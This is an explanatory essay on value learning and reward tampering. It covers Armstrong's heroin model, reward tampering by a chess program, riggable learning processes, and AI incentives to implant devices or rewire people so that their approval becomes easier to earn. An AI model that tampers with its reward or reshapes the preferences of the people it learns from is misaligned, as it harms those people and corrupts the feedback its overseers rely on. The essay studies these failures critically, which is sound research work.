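# Can direct manipulation of reward corrupt simulated human preferences in value learning?

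## The question and the ideas it rests on

Value learning is an approach to AI design in which the system works out what people value from evidence, such as their choices and judgements, and acts on the result, instead of following a goal its designers wrote in advance. The evidence comes from people or from a model of people. A drug, an electrode in the brain or skilful persuasion can change what someone wants and what they will approve of. A value-learning AI may therefore mistake approval produced in these ways for the person's own, and it may also have a reason to produce that approval itself.

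Suppose an AI must decide whether to give a person an implant that stimulates the brain's reward system. The person objects now and can explain why. A month after the operation, they would approve of the implant and resist any attempt to remove it. The AI's model of this person predicts both answers correctly. Which answer does a value learner count as the person's preference?

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a milder case. Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat well. The assistant's training rewards her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than pressing her to change her habits. By the end, Alice is content and endorses what the assistant did, though at the start she might have found the outcome horrifying. The assistant influences Alice through conversation, whereas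 the device uses direct stimulation to raise reward without providing any of the things that reward normally responds to.

### How an AI learns what people value

People turn to value learning because attempts to write values down go badly. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares argues that a superintelligent machine would do what its program specified, and that the program might be a poor match for its makers' intentions. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) define a value learner as an agent that tries to bring about good states of the world, as judged by a true utility function (a rule that gives every state a number), but starts out ignorant of that function and has to learn it from its observations. The essay *What is ambitious value learning?* sets the most demanding goal, which is for the AI to learn what humans care about well enough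 to make the world better for them than they could themselves.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is one way to attempt this. The AI observes what a person does and infers the reward function that the person is maximising, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and finds behaviour that earns a lot of it. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* assumes that the behaviour is optimal, and *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) still describes such methods as assuming that people pursue what they want effectively.

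Many versions loosen that assumption a little. The most common repair, as Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, explain, is Boltzmann rationality, under which the probability of a choice $c$ rises with the exponential of its expected utility:

$$P(c) \propto \exp(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U(c)])$$

At $\beta = 0$ the person chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows their choices approach perfection. The model therefore allows for random mistakes but not systematic ones, so a compulsion that pushes the same way every time looks like a strong preference (heroin is the usual example). With the device, the answer IRL gives depends on when the AI observed the person. Before the operation the person walks out of the clinic, and afterwards they keep the battery charged. IRL can recover a reward function from the behavior in either period, but it has no rule for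 choosing which period to use.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined assistance games, also called CIRL games, in which a human and a robot share one payoff. Only the human knows the parameter $\theta$ that determines the reward. The robot infers $\theta$ from the human's actions, which may include deliberate teaching. For example, a robot that watches its owner make coffee every morning should learn to help without seeking coffee for itself.

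The definition makes $\theta$ static, but in the device case the human's preference changes. A robot that follows the definition strictly cannot represent that change. It has to fit a no today and a yes next month to a single fixed $\theta$, perhaps by treating one of them as a mistake. Ten years later, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) lets the preference vary from round to round, provided that nature fixes the whole sequence before play begins. The paper also proves fundamental limits on learning when an adversary can choose each preference based on earlier rounds. The device breaks the paper's condition even without an adversary, since the later preference exists only because of what the AI did.

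Learning from human ratings asks people to judge behaviour, which is useful when they could not demonstrate it. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed contractors pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, from Atari games and simulated robots, and asked which clip was better. The AI observes these verdicts and infers a reward function $\hat r$ that predicts them:

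$$\hat P[\text{clip 1 preferred}] = \frac{\exp \sum \hat r(\text{clip 1})}{\exp \sum \hat r(\text{clip 1}) + \exp \sum \hat r(\text{clip 2})}$$

Each sum runs over the moments of a clip. The network that computes $\hat r$ is a reward model, and the AI trains to score highly on it. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10 per cent chance that a rater answers at random, which accounts for carelessness but not for a rater whose standards have changed since the AI began its work.

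The term *modelled human* covers anything that an AI uses to predict a person's choices or approvals, from a reward model, which is very simple, to a full brain simulation, which would be very detailed.

### Choice, craving, pleasure, reward and endorsement

Asking whether the person wants the device after the operation mixes up several different things. Their choice is what they do, such as turning up for a new battery. A craving is a pull towards more stimulation, which they can feel while wishing they did not. Pleasure is how the stimulation feels. Reward is the signal that trains a learning system, whether a number in a program or its counterpart in a brain, and the device raises it directly. Endorsement is the approval of an outcome that the person would stand by after thinking it over.

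Pleasure, craving and endorsement can occur separately. Brain stimulation can produce pleasure, cravings for more stimulation, or both, as the essayist Brian Tomasik notes. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, sort preferences into four layers: short-term wants, instrumental goals, identity and abstract values. Cravings belong with the short-term wants. Endorsement draws on the deeper layers, particularly a person's views about their own motives and which of them should guide their conduct. Medicine already relies on a similar distinction. Kanwal and Tran point to accounts of informed consent that separate a patient's autonomous preferences from those caused by coercion or illness.

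The device case has an easy version and a hard one. In the easy version, the person says yes because they crave the next pulse, but they would regret the whole thing if they had time to reflect with the device switched off. An AI that counts this yes as endorsement has misread the person, and a better understanding of psychology would correct the mistake. In the hard version, the person reflects carefully with the device off and still approves. Here the AI reads the person correctly, so any problem with counting the approval must come from something other than confusing craving with endorsement.

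### Whose reward the AI interferes with

Wireheading means obtaining reward by interfering with the reward system or its measurement. The idea goes back to experiments with electrodes in animals' brains. Writers now apply the word to both people and AIs, which causes some confusion.

Everitt and Hutter illustrate the AI's side with a chess program that gets a reward of 1 for winning and −1 for losing. A moderately capable program tries to win, but a sufficiently capable one could alter its sensors to report 1 whatever the result of the game. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) divides such tampering by its target. An AI might rewrite the program that computes its reward, corrupt the information that reaches that program, or influence the human feedback that trains the program.

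When an AI tampers with a human's reward, the change happens inside the person, and the AI's own sensors and code may still work correctly. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) also locates the change in preferences within the user, and argues that harmful changes can follow even from an AI whose rewards match the user's true utility. If that is right, securing the AI's reward against every form of hacking is not enough to protect the human's preferences.

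The two kinds of tampering overlap when a human's approval supplies the AI's reward. The human is then part of the AI's reward process, so the AI can raise its score by stimulating the human. Everitt and colleagues mention a possible present-day example, the hypothesis that social media algorithms influence users' emotions to collect more "likes".

Value learning sounds like a cure for wireheading, since a value learner cares about the state of the world and uses reward only as evidence. Everitt and Hutter show that this is not enough. Their example gives the chess program two candidate utility functions. Under the true one, $u_1$, losing is worth −1, and under the other, $u_2$, losing is worth 1. A neutral outcome is worth 0 under both. The program starts out giving $u_1$ a probability of 2/3 and $u_2$ a probability of 1/3, so on its current beliefs losing is worth

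$$\tfrac{2}{3}(-1) + \tfrac{1}{3}(1) = -\tfrac{1}{3}$$

and it ought to prefer the neutral outcome. But suppose it can lose and at the same time fix its sensor to report 1. A report of 1 after a loss is possible only under $u_2$. The program's belief in $u_2$ therefore jumps to certainty, and by that new standard losing is worth 1. An unconstrained value learner will take this option. It arranges its evidence so that the easier goal appears to be the true one. Everitt and Hutter add that IRL has the same weakness.

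Their remedy is to permit only actions for which the reward the AI predicts it will receive matches the reward it would expect from its current beliefs about utility. Tampering with the sensor fails this test. Fitting the device also fails if the designer treats the person's present values as the true utility function and the later approval as a corrupted reading of it, because the AI then predicts a yes where its beliefs about the person lead it to expect a no. But the test rules out the device only because the designer has already decided that the earlier answer is the one that counts.

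### Three points at which corruption can enter

**Changing the person.** The AI may change the real person and then learn from the result. For example, it implants the device, asks for the person's opinion, and records a yes. Much gentler methods than surgery also work. Kanwal and Tran cite the finding that people favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its mortality rate, although the odds are identical. This evidence suggests that even asking a question can shift the answer a little, so a rule against all influence would forbid an AI from asking people questions.

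**Consulting a changed person who does not exist yet.** The AI may also leave the person alone, consult a model of them as they would be with the device, and take the simulated person's approval as permission to operate. A rule against influencing people while the AI is learning would not prevent this, because no one has touched the real person when the AI decides. Some of the more ambitious proposals build in this possibility. *What is ambitious value learning?* assumes, for the sake of argument, that we can place a human in any simulated environment, with fake memories of their life so far, and watch what they do. A commenter objected that someone with different life experiences becomes a different person with different values. The essay's author replied that if this is true, any framework built on finding the true human utility function is doomed. The author also suggested starting from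 the present person, with their real memories intact. This narrows the range of people the AI consults, but it leaves open what the AI should do with a simulated future in which the present person gets the device.

**Fooling the model.** In the third route, the AI searches for inputs that distort the model of the human. A reward model is trained on only a sample of situations, and an AI that optimises hard against it may find one that scores high but that no version of the person, with or without the device, would approve of. Christiano and colleagues encountered this in practice, and report that continuing to collect human comparisons during training kept the AI from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward function.

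### Why better prediction is not enough

If the AI has exploited an error in its model of the person, a better model helps, because the error is a difference between what the model predicts and what the person would say. In the hard version of the device case, the person will actually approve, so the prediction is correct even though the approval is corrupted. A more accurate model will predict the same approval with more confidence.

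Carroll and colleagues supply a notation that shows what is missing. They let $\theta$ stand for the person's whole cognitive state, including beliefs and emotions as well as preferences, and write $R_\theta$ for the evaluations that go with it. For the act of fitting the device,

$$R_{\text{before}}(\text{fit}) < 0 \quad\text{and}\quad R_{\text{after}}(\text{fit}) > 0$$

Even if the AI knows both values exactly, and knows exactly how the operation turns one state into the other, it still needs to know which $R$ to use when choosing an action. No fact about the person's future answers determines that. Carroll and colleagues point out that listing $\theta$ among the facts about the world doesn't help, because the same question remains of whose evaluation counts.

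Whether to trust the later approval depends on a judgement about which changes in a person are legitimate. If the device is replaced with a treatment that a severely depressed patient refuses while ill and is grateful for once well, the inequalities are the same, but many people would now side with the later answer. Everitt and Hutter's test, with the patient's present values taken as the truth, would forbid this treatment along with the device. Carroll and colleagues make the general point that changing the story can reverse our verdict on an influence even when the mathematics stays the same. Someone has to build the judgement about legitimacy into the AI, or into the process by which it learns, because predicting the person's answers more precisely does not supply it.

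## How a learner can mistake induced craving for a preference

An AI with no rule about which changes in a person are legitimate still has to explain a changed person's behavior, and the most obvious explanation is that the person wanted to act that way. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, built a small model of this mistake in *Heroin model*, a post online by September 2016.

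### Armstrong's heroin model

The AI can either force heroin on a human, written $F$, or leave the human alone, written $\neg F$. The human then seeks heroin strongly, seeks it mildly, stays indifferent, avoids it mildly or avoids it strongly. These responses have almost no utility in themselves and matter only as evidence of what the human wants. In Armstrong's world, the human strongly seeks more heroin after a forced dose and mildly avoids it otherwise.

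The AI considers 25 utility functions that the human might have. The function $U(x,y)$ describes a human who wants heroin to degree $x$ if the AI forces it on them and to degree $y$ if not, on a scale from 2 (strongly wants it) to −2 (strongly wants to avoid it). Forcing heroin then has utility $x$, and refraining has utility $-y$. Five of the functions are simple, with the same attitude in both cases. The other twenty are compound, such as $U(2,-1)$, which describes a human who strongly wants heroin if forced and mildly wants to avoid it if not. The AI connects these functions to behaviour by assuming that the human is rational, so it expects a human with $U(2,-1)$ to seek heroin strongly after an injection and avoid it mildly without one.

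Armstrong starts the AI off with sensible beliefs, using numbers that are only illustrative. It gives a probability of 0.45 to $U(-2,-2)$ and 0.45 to $U(-1,-1)$, which leaves 0.1 for the other 23 functions. Even if that last tenth all went to the function most favourable to heroin, the sums would be

$$E[F] = 0.45(-2) + 0.45(-1) + 0.1(2) = -1.15$$

$$E[\neg F] = 0.45(2) + 0.45(1) + 0.1(-2) = 1.15$$

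so the AI leaves the human alone.

Now suppose that the AI learns, before it acts, exactly how humans would respond with and without a forced dose of heroin. This rules out the two functions it had thought most likely, because both predict that the human will avoid heroin even after a forced dose. Only $U(2,-1)$ fits both responses. If the AI had split the last tenth of probability evenly, the probability of this function rises from about 0.004 to 1. Under $U(2,-1)$, forcing heroin is worth 2 and refraining is worth 1, so the AI chooses to force heroin, even though it has only predicted what a drugged human would do.

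Everything the AI learned was true. Its mistake was to assume that the human is rational in both cases, and this assumption did no harm while the AI knew too little to apply it. Armstrong's correction is that a forced injection makes any human seek heroin, whatever they value:

$$P(\text{seek strongly} \mid F, U) = 1 \quad \text{for every } U$$

The craving then carries no information about $U$, and the AI learns only from the human's mild avoidance when sober. With the same starting numbers, the AI ends up assigning $U(-1,-1)$ a probability of about 0.96. Forcing heroin is worth about −0.95 and refraining is worth 1.

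The AI can't find this correction by watching people more closely. Armstrong points out that any behaviour is rational for a sufficiently complicated utility function, so better predictions of the human only make the AI more confident in $U(2,-1)$. It also doesn't model itself as changing anyone's preferences, because it treats the utility function, including the clause about forced heroin, as a fixed fact about the human. In a riggable learning process, by contrast, the AI can shift the expected result by its choice of actions.

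### The comparison that behaviour leaves open

A commenter on the post found a gap in the argument. The human in the model never decides whether the AI injects them, so subtracting some amount $c$ (the commenter used 1,000) from their utility everywhere in the forced case would not change their behavior. Forcing heroin is then worth $2 - c$, while refraining is still worth 1, so the AI injects only if it expects $c$ to be less than 1. The human's responses in either case give no evidence about $c$, so the AI can rely only on its prior. Armstrong's list of 25 functions contains no shifted versions, which amounts to assuming that $c$ is zero.

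Armstrong replied that shifts of this kind cause trouble in any comparison of two utility functions, which must first be normalised to a common scale. The same procedure might work between the two halves of a compound function. He added that the model originally used reward signals, and that the strength of the human's search served as an estimate of the reward's size. The commenter asked why a desperate search shows that having heroin is very good, when it could equally show that lacking it is very bad. Armstrong conceded that this was a good point.

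The commenter also proposed a normalisation. Suppose some event always accompanies the injection and the human can influence it. A rational human will try to bring the event about if they prefer the heroin branch, and try to prevent it if they dread that branch. If the human does neither, the AI should treat the two branches as equally good, so it has no reason to inject.

This works rather well for the brain implant. The person can walk out of the clinic beforehand, and they resist removal afterwards. Both actions fit a stable ranking in which never having the device is best, keeping it once fitted is second, and losing it is worst. An AI that saw both periods and assumed perfect rationality could adopt this ranking, and would then decline to remove the device. But the ranking can't account for the person's later statement that they are glad it was removed. And if someone first seeks out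 heroin in a moment of despair, the same normalisation counts the act as a preference for the heroin branch, because it relies on the person's initial choice being a good one.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, returned to the problem with every reward confined between −1 and 1. That bound rules out subtracting 1,000, although smaller shifts within the range remain possible. Their AI can override the human, who then perfectly pursues a replacement reward that the AI itself picks. The AI gives a small probability $\varepsilon$ to the "twisted" hypothesis that the human's true reward is the ordinary one in normal life and the replacement one after an override. Overriding is then worth

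$$\varepsilon V_{\text{replacement}} + (1-\varepsilon) V_{\text{ordinary}}$$

where $V_{\text{ordinary}}$ is how well the overridden behaviour does by the human's ordinary reward. To illustrate, let $\varepsilon$ be 0.01, let ordinary life score 0.6 per step, and let the replacement reward be so easy that it scores 1. The AI gains by overriding if this costs the human less than about 0.004 per step by their ordinary standards. Heroin would wreck a life by those standards and so fail the test, but a gentle override might pass.

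If the human is less than perfectly rational, the AI also has an incentive to override them so that they pursue their own ordinary reward flawlessly, since this can raise its score. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that their formalism doesn't yet capture mental integrity or self-determination, so the sum includes no penalty for overriding the human.

I would not take the heroin model, then, as a proof that a value learner will drug people.

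It shows only that the AI can't learn how being on heroin compares with being off it by watching what people do in each condition, so whether it injects them depends on something other than observation.

### Many explanations for one pattern of behaviour

The rationality assumption is one example of a planner, an assumption about how a person's values lead to their actions, including mistakes and compulsions. Armstrong and Mindermann treat a planner $p$ as a function that takes a reward $R$ and returns a policy $\pi$, which specifies what the person would do in every situation. A planner and a reward are compatible with the person if $p(R) = \pi$. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the AI already knows $\pi$ perfectly, to make its task as easy as possible.

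Even then, every reward is compatible with some planner, since a planner could ignore the reward and always output $\pi$. The table applies their main examples to a person who avoids heroin when sober and seeks it after a forced dose, and all five planner-reward pairs predict the same behaviour.

| Planner | Reward | What an AI serving this reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible when sober, overridden by the drug | Favours avoiding heroin | Leave the person alone |
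| The same planner with its aim reversed | Favours taking heroin | Inject |
| Always takes the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Find nothing to improve |
| Always takes the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Treat everything the person does as a mistake |
| Ignores reward | 0 everywhere | Be indifferent between all actions |

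Preferring the simplest compatible pair can't separate the sensible reading of the person from its exact opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a description of the object. Applying the planner to the reward in any compatible pair yields $\pi$ in one short step, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than $\pi$. Other short programs turn $\pi$ into the three degenerate pairs at the bottom of the table, so the complexity of those pairs is within a small constant of the lowest possible. Reversing both the planner and the reward adds little more than two minus signs to the program, so the opposite reading is almost as simple as the sensible one.

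They also argue that the sensible pair is longer than the degenerate ones because it contains judgements that $\pi$ does not supply. In one study they cite, American and Indian observers explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. The order of questions can even change how someone describes their own values.

This last step is a conjecture with qualitative support. The proof of the rest assumes a "reasonable" programming language, since a contrived one could make the sensible pair very short. According to an editor's note on Armstrong's plainer account, the proof is also specific to Kolmogorov complexity and doesn't clearly carry over to other ways of favouring simple models. But Armstrong and Mindermann do sketch why counting a program's running time as well as its length wouldn't help.

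Even full knowledge of an agent's algorithm may not reveal what it prefers. Armstrong's plainer account describes a machine whose whole algorithm is known. It presses one button until an observer presses a switch, then presses a second button until the observer presses the switch again. The same algorithm is consistent with three readings. The machine may like the first button, in which case the switch works like coercive brain surgery. It may like the second, in which case the switch frees it from a tiresome obligation. Or the switch may change which button it enjoys.

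Evidence from inside an agent can still help a learner infer its preferences if someone interprets that evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who calls a bet at poker either to win money or to lose it to Bob, whom she wants to flatter. She probably wants the money if her code estimates Bob's hand from the cards, and probably wants to flatter him if it estimates his hand from his behavior. This inference works only if the parts of her code mean what their names suggest, and the parts of a brain aren't labeled.

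### What a normative assumption adds

People often agree about each other's motives, so they must be relying on something besides observation and a preference for simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption, which is a belief about which rewards are likely, or about what counts as roughly rational, that observation alone cannot supply. Such an assumption lets a learner choose between combinations of reward and rationality that predict the same behaviour. In the heroin model, the assumption that a forced injection overrides a person's preferences was enough to make the AI behave as intended.

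The essay *Normative assumptions* discusses another assumption, that people's stated regrets are accurate. If so, when someone says "I knew it was the wrong decision when I made it", the AI can infer that their planner was at fault and their reward favored a different choice. This would help in the easy version of the device case but not in the hard one, where the person has no regrets to report.

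Three versions of one experiment in the same essay show how much these assumptions have to cover. In the first, people offer more for a product after hearing a high but irrelevant number. In the second, they offer more because the seller has complimented them instead of insulting them. In the third, the seller's remarks and the buyer's decision will be broadcast to the world. The essay describes the first change as a bias, the third as perfectly rational, and the second as somewhere in between. The behaviour is the same each time, but our view of which circumstances ought to matter differs. The same difficulty arises with the brain implant and the treatment for depression.

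The essay argues that a database of human statements labelled true or misleading would not avoid this problem, because the labels are human judgements too. It instead proposes teaching the AI to recognise the emotions and personal narratives that people treat as important before letting it interpret their answers. This approach still relies on human judgement, but designers choose which judgements come first.

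Armstrong and a commenter on his plainer account disagreed about how many assumptions would be enough. The commenter thought a few obvious ones would do. He pointed out that he had picked up a knife that morning and made a sandwich instead of stabbing himself, which already rules out many absurd rewards. Armstrong answered that ruling out particular rewards is easy, but that so many wrong ones remain that supplying enough examples amounts to writing the right reward by hand. The commenter may well be right about ordinary behaviour such as making a sandwich. Induced craving is harder, because an addict's search for heroin is also an example of behaviour, and someone has to decide whether to include it in the data.

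Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, think a full list of assumptions would be too complex to write by hand, and expect developers to add them by trial and error. They also warn that an AI which learns about people's irrationalities in the process can exploit them. In their simulation, a recommender picks one of 1,000 videos a day to maximise the chance that a user watches to the end. When given full information about the user's preferences and irrationalities, it succeeds about 77 per cent of the time but leaves the user worse off than if they had done something else. A recommender that picks the video the user would most prefer succeeds only about 46 per cent of the time but leaves the user better off. Among the systems that maximise completed views, the one initially given information about only the user's preferences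 does the least harm. These results are largely built into the simulation's formulas, so they illustrate the danger but don't measure it.

### Treating reward as evidence

In *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* (2024), Wentworth and Lorell propose an assumption that directly addresses drugs and electrodes. They assume that people have beliefs about their own values and treat the brain's reward signals as evidence for or against those beliefs. Their example is escamoles, a Mexican dish. You enjoy the taste and conclude that escamoles are good. When you find out that they are ant larvae, you feel disgusted and lower your opinion. Then you remember that you have an automatic aversion to putting insects in your mouth. That aversion explains the disgust whether or not escamoles conflict with your values, so you partly restore your earlier opinion.

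Statisticians call this explaining away, and it works the same way for a drug rush. Suppose an AI thinks there is a 0.1 probability that a person really values some activity. It then detects a strong reward signal, which it would expect with probability 0.8 if they value the activity and 0.05 if they don't. (All these numbers are illustrative.) By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{values it} \mid \text{signal}) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.8}{0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.05} = 0.64$$

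Now suppose the AI knows that an electrode was running, and that the electrode produces the signal with probability 0.99 whatever the person values:

$$P(\text{values it} \mid \text{signal, electrode}) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.99}{0.1 \times 0.99 + 0.9 \times 0.99} = 0.1$$

The signal then has no effect, and the AI returns to its initial probability. This is the same step as Armstrong's correction to the heroin model, applied to a reward signal instead of behaviour. Explaining away the signal never counts as evidence against the activity, so an AI that began with a probability of 0.9 would stay at 0.9.

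For this calculation, someone must tell the AI that the electrode is a separate cause to discount. Otherwise, it uses the first sum and gets 0.64. In *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, Wentworth and Lorell compare this to watching television. If half the screen turns blue, you conclude that the set is faulty, not that the object on the screen has changed, because you know how televisions fail. They say people similarly know that a drug rush is a standard way for the reward stream to get hacked.

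They do count a change in values as real if ageing or pregnancy alters someone's rewards over a long period and the new rewards consistently point to different values. This creates a problem with the implant, because although a single pulse looks like a malfunction, a device that runs for twenty years alters rewards physically, consistently and over a long period, just as ageing does.

Their general test is whether a single set of values gives a compact description of the reward signals, and a commenter applied it to rats. Rats find salt unpleasant until their bodies run short of it, and then they find it rewarding. The commenter preferred to say that the rat had valued a stable bodily state all along. One reply was that this is correct if one set of values compresses the signals better than two. Someone could describe the implanted person the same way, as having always valued whatever produces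 reward. Armstrong and Mindermann's result concerns behaviour, not reward signals, so it doesn't refute the test, but it is a reason not to expect that the most compact description will be the one we would endorse.

People also disagree about their own cases. Another commenter on the post said that some drug users call their drug awesome and say they value it, while others say it hacks their reward system. The commenter also described someone whose allergy pill makes them tired. At first they resent the tiredness as an intrusion, but eventually they give up on work and just want to sleep. If the AI gets its list of discounted causes from the person, the list will probably change after the operation. If designers write the list, they decide which influences are part of the person and which are interference.

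The list matters even more in the hard version of the device case, because the device is off when the person approves, so the AI cannot attribute the approval to a current signal. It would have to trace the approval back to earlier pulses and discount what the person learned from them. But ordinary upbringing also works through reward. One comment describes a child whose friends happen to prize dutiful work, and who comes to feel good about working. A rule that discounts everything learned from outside influences on reward would discount that child's values too.

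In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx gives a reason to keep some distinction of this kind. People treat pressing a button to maximise their reward signal as pathological, and can resist doing so on reflection. If they simply valued the signal, the best life would consist of pressing the button.

### When predictions of reward pass for reward

A learner can make a related mistake about someone who has never touched a drug. People often choose a thing for what it leads to, and a value estimate is a prediction of that later reward. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, studied what happens when these estimates leak into a learned reward function. They write $r$ for the person's true reward, $V_*$ for the correct value estimate and $\hat r$ for what the AI learns. The AI conflates reward and value to degree $\beta$ if, apart from a change of scale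 and a constant,

$$\hat r = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_*$$

Their main example has three states. The common state gives a reward of 0, and an agent that tries to leave it succeeds with only a small probability $\epsilon$ at each step. Leaving takes the agent to an instrumental state, which gives a reward of −1. From there it can stay or move to the terminal goal, which gives a large reward $M$ and sends the agent back to the common state. The person wants the agent to keep repeating this cycle. The worst it can do is stay in the instrumental state forever, earning −1 per step.

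Let $\epsilon$ be 0.01 and $M$ be 100. Going round the loop earns an average true reward of about 0.97 per step. The instrumental state has a high value, about 97 more than the common state, because the terminal goal comes next. If 3 per cent of that value leaks into the learned reward, the instrumental state appears to be worth about 1.94 instead of −1. Under the learned reward, staying there earns 1.94 per step, whereas going round earns about 1. The AI therefore stays, and the person gets the worst possible outcome. By the formulas in the paper's 2025 version, by Marklund and colleagues, staying starts to earn more than going round when the leak is just over 2 per cent.

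Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, this happens once $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough. They also show how conflation can arise from a common method of reward learning, which Christiano and colleagues used to learn from pairs of clips. The method assumes that people judge a clip only by the reward within it. If people also count the reward they expect after the clip ends, the learned reward can completely conflate reward with value. Given unlimited data, and comparisons between single steps that link up all the states, it equals the value estimate plus a constant. Longer clips produce a mixture of reward and value.

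The theorems about severe misalignment apply only to the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues say their definition of conflation is probably too strict to hold exactly in real settings. But they point to an earlier experiment with the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The agent had to use a ladder to reach a key, and its learned reward was high when it moved up the ladder. It climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

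Separating value from reward more carefully may also miss part of what a person values. Aronowitz argues in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* that neither the reward of outcomes nor the expected value of actions fully accounts for what a person values.

Marklund and colleagues assume that the person's value estimates are accurate. If a drug inflates those estimates, a smaller mistake is enough to make the AI go wrong. In the example above, doubling the apparent advantage of the instrumental state lowers the tipping point from about 2 per cent to about 1 per cent.

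## When learning gives the AI a reason to change the person

In the heroin model, the AI reaches a wrong conclusion about what someone wants and then acts on it. An AI can also act to reach a particular conclusion, like the chess program that lost on purpose and fixed its sensor. This happens when the AI's actions affect what it will learn about its goal, and some possible goals are easier to achieve than others. A brain implant that makes a person easy to please is then useful to the AI because it gives the AI an easier goal.

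### Scoring actions by a later goal

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, gave an early definition of value learners, which requires only that someone tell the agent what counts as evidence about the utility function. In simplified notation, Dewey's agent chooses the action

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_h P(h \mid a) \sum_U P(U \mid h)\,U(h)$$

Here $h$ is a complete history of what the agent does and observes, and $P(h \mid a)$ is the probability of that history if the agent takes action $a$ now. $P(U \mid h)$ is the probability that $U$ is the right utility function, given that history. The agent therefore judges each possible future by the beliefs about utility it would hold at the end of that future, not by the ones it holds now.

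The essay *Value learners & wireheading* explains this with a drone that has to bring you a sandwich, either at home or at work, and doesn't know where you are. Suppose, for illustration, that delivering to the right place scores 1, delivering to the wrong place scores 0, and finding out where you are subtracts 0.1. The drone's present mixture of utility functions scores each destination at 0.5, so finding out first only lowers the score to 0.4. The utility function it will hold after finding out scores the same plan at 0.9. A drone that used only its present mixture would never choose to find out where you are.

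The essay also points out that the inner sum in Dewey's formula depends only on $h$, which makes it an ordinary utility function over histories. The agent's ultimate goal never changes, and what that goal is depends on the rule $P(U \mid h)$ that the designer supplies.

The essay tests such designs by asking whether the AI would gain by pressing a magic button that rewrites human brains. In its example, an AI flags the 9s in a set of handwritten digits, and people's corrections train the function that scores its flags. If the AI judges its plans by the scoring function it expects to have later, and its plans can affect the people who make the corrections, it has a reason to press the button. The rewritten people could approve of every flag, which would make them all score well. The essay suggests having the AI predict future corrections with a model in which its actions don't affect how people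 make them. This model is deliberately false, and the essay concedes that this is a strange way to reason.

The implant is a button of this kind. Suppose the AI treats the person's answer in a month as settling its goal. If the answer is no, helping them with their present aims is worth 1 to the AI. If the answer is yes, keeping the willing person stimulated is worth 10. Even after subtracting 1 for the operation, the AI scores 9 by operating and 1 by leaving the person alone.

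### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

According to the essay, Dewey noted that an agent with well-behaved probabilities cannot deliberately make one utility function more probable. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) set out conditions under which some kinds of agent choose their values for their own convenience, and described an "indifferent" agent that doesn't. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gave two precise versions of good behaviour for an AI that learns its reward function while acting on it.

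They represent a learning process $\rho$ by the probability $P(R \mid h, \rho)$ that it gives each reward function $R$ after a complete history $h$. Their AI maximises the same double sum as Dewey's, with $R$ in place of $U$. The average of the possible reward functions after a history, weighted by their probabilities, is

$$e_\rho(h) = \sum_R P(R \mid h, \rho)\,R$$

A process is unriggable if the AI's choices make no difference to the average it should expect. That is, for initial beliefs $\xi$ about the environment,

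$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi, \xi)\,e_\rho(h)$$

has to come out the same for every policy $\pi$, both at the start and from any later point. If some policy changes the sum, the process is riggable.

An uninfluenceable process meets a stricter condition, which is that facts about the environment fix the goal. There has to be a rule $\eta$ that assigns reward functions to each possible environment $\mu$ in such a way that

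$$P(R \mid h, \rho) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h, \xi)$$

The AI can investigate which environment it is in, but nothing it does will change the reward function that goes with that environment.

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a child who asks one parent what career to pursue and takes the answer as final. The child can earn rewards more easily as a banker than as a doctor, so the banker's reward function $R_B$ gives a reward of 10 and the doctor's, $R_D$, gives 1. The learning rule is always the same, and only the child's beliefs about the parents vary.

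| What the child believes | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Uninfluenceable |
| All four pairs of answers are equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Unriggable, but the child can influence it |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

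When the parents agree, the right career is already a fact about the world, and asking either parent reveals it. When all four pairs of answers are equally likely, the child expects 5.5 from asking either parent and so can't push the result towards banking. But no rule $\eta$ fits this second case. If the mother would say banker and the father would say doctor, asking the mother makes the child certain of $R_B$, while asking the father makes the child certain of $R_D$. The rule $\eta$ would therefore have to assign both $R_B$ and $R_D$ to the same environment, which is impossible.

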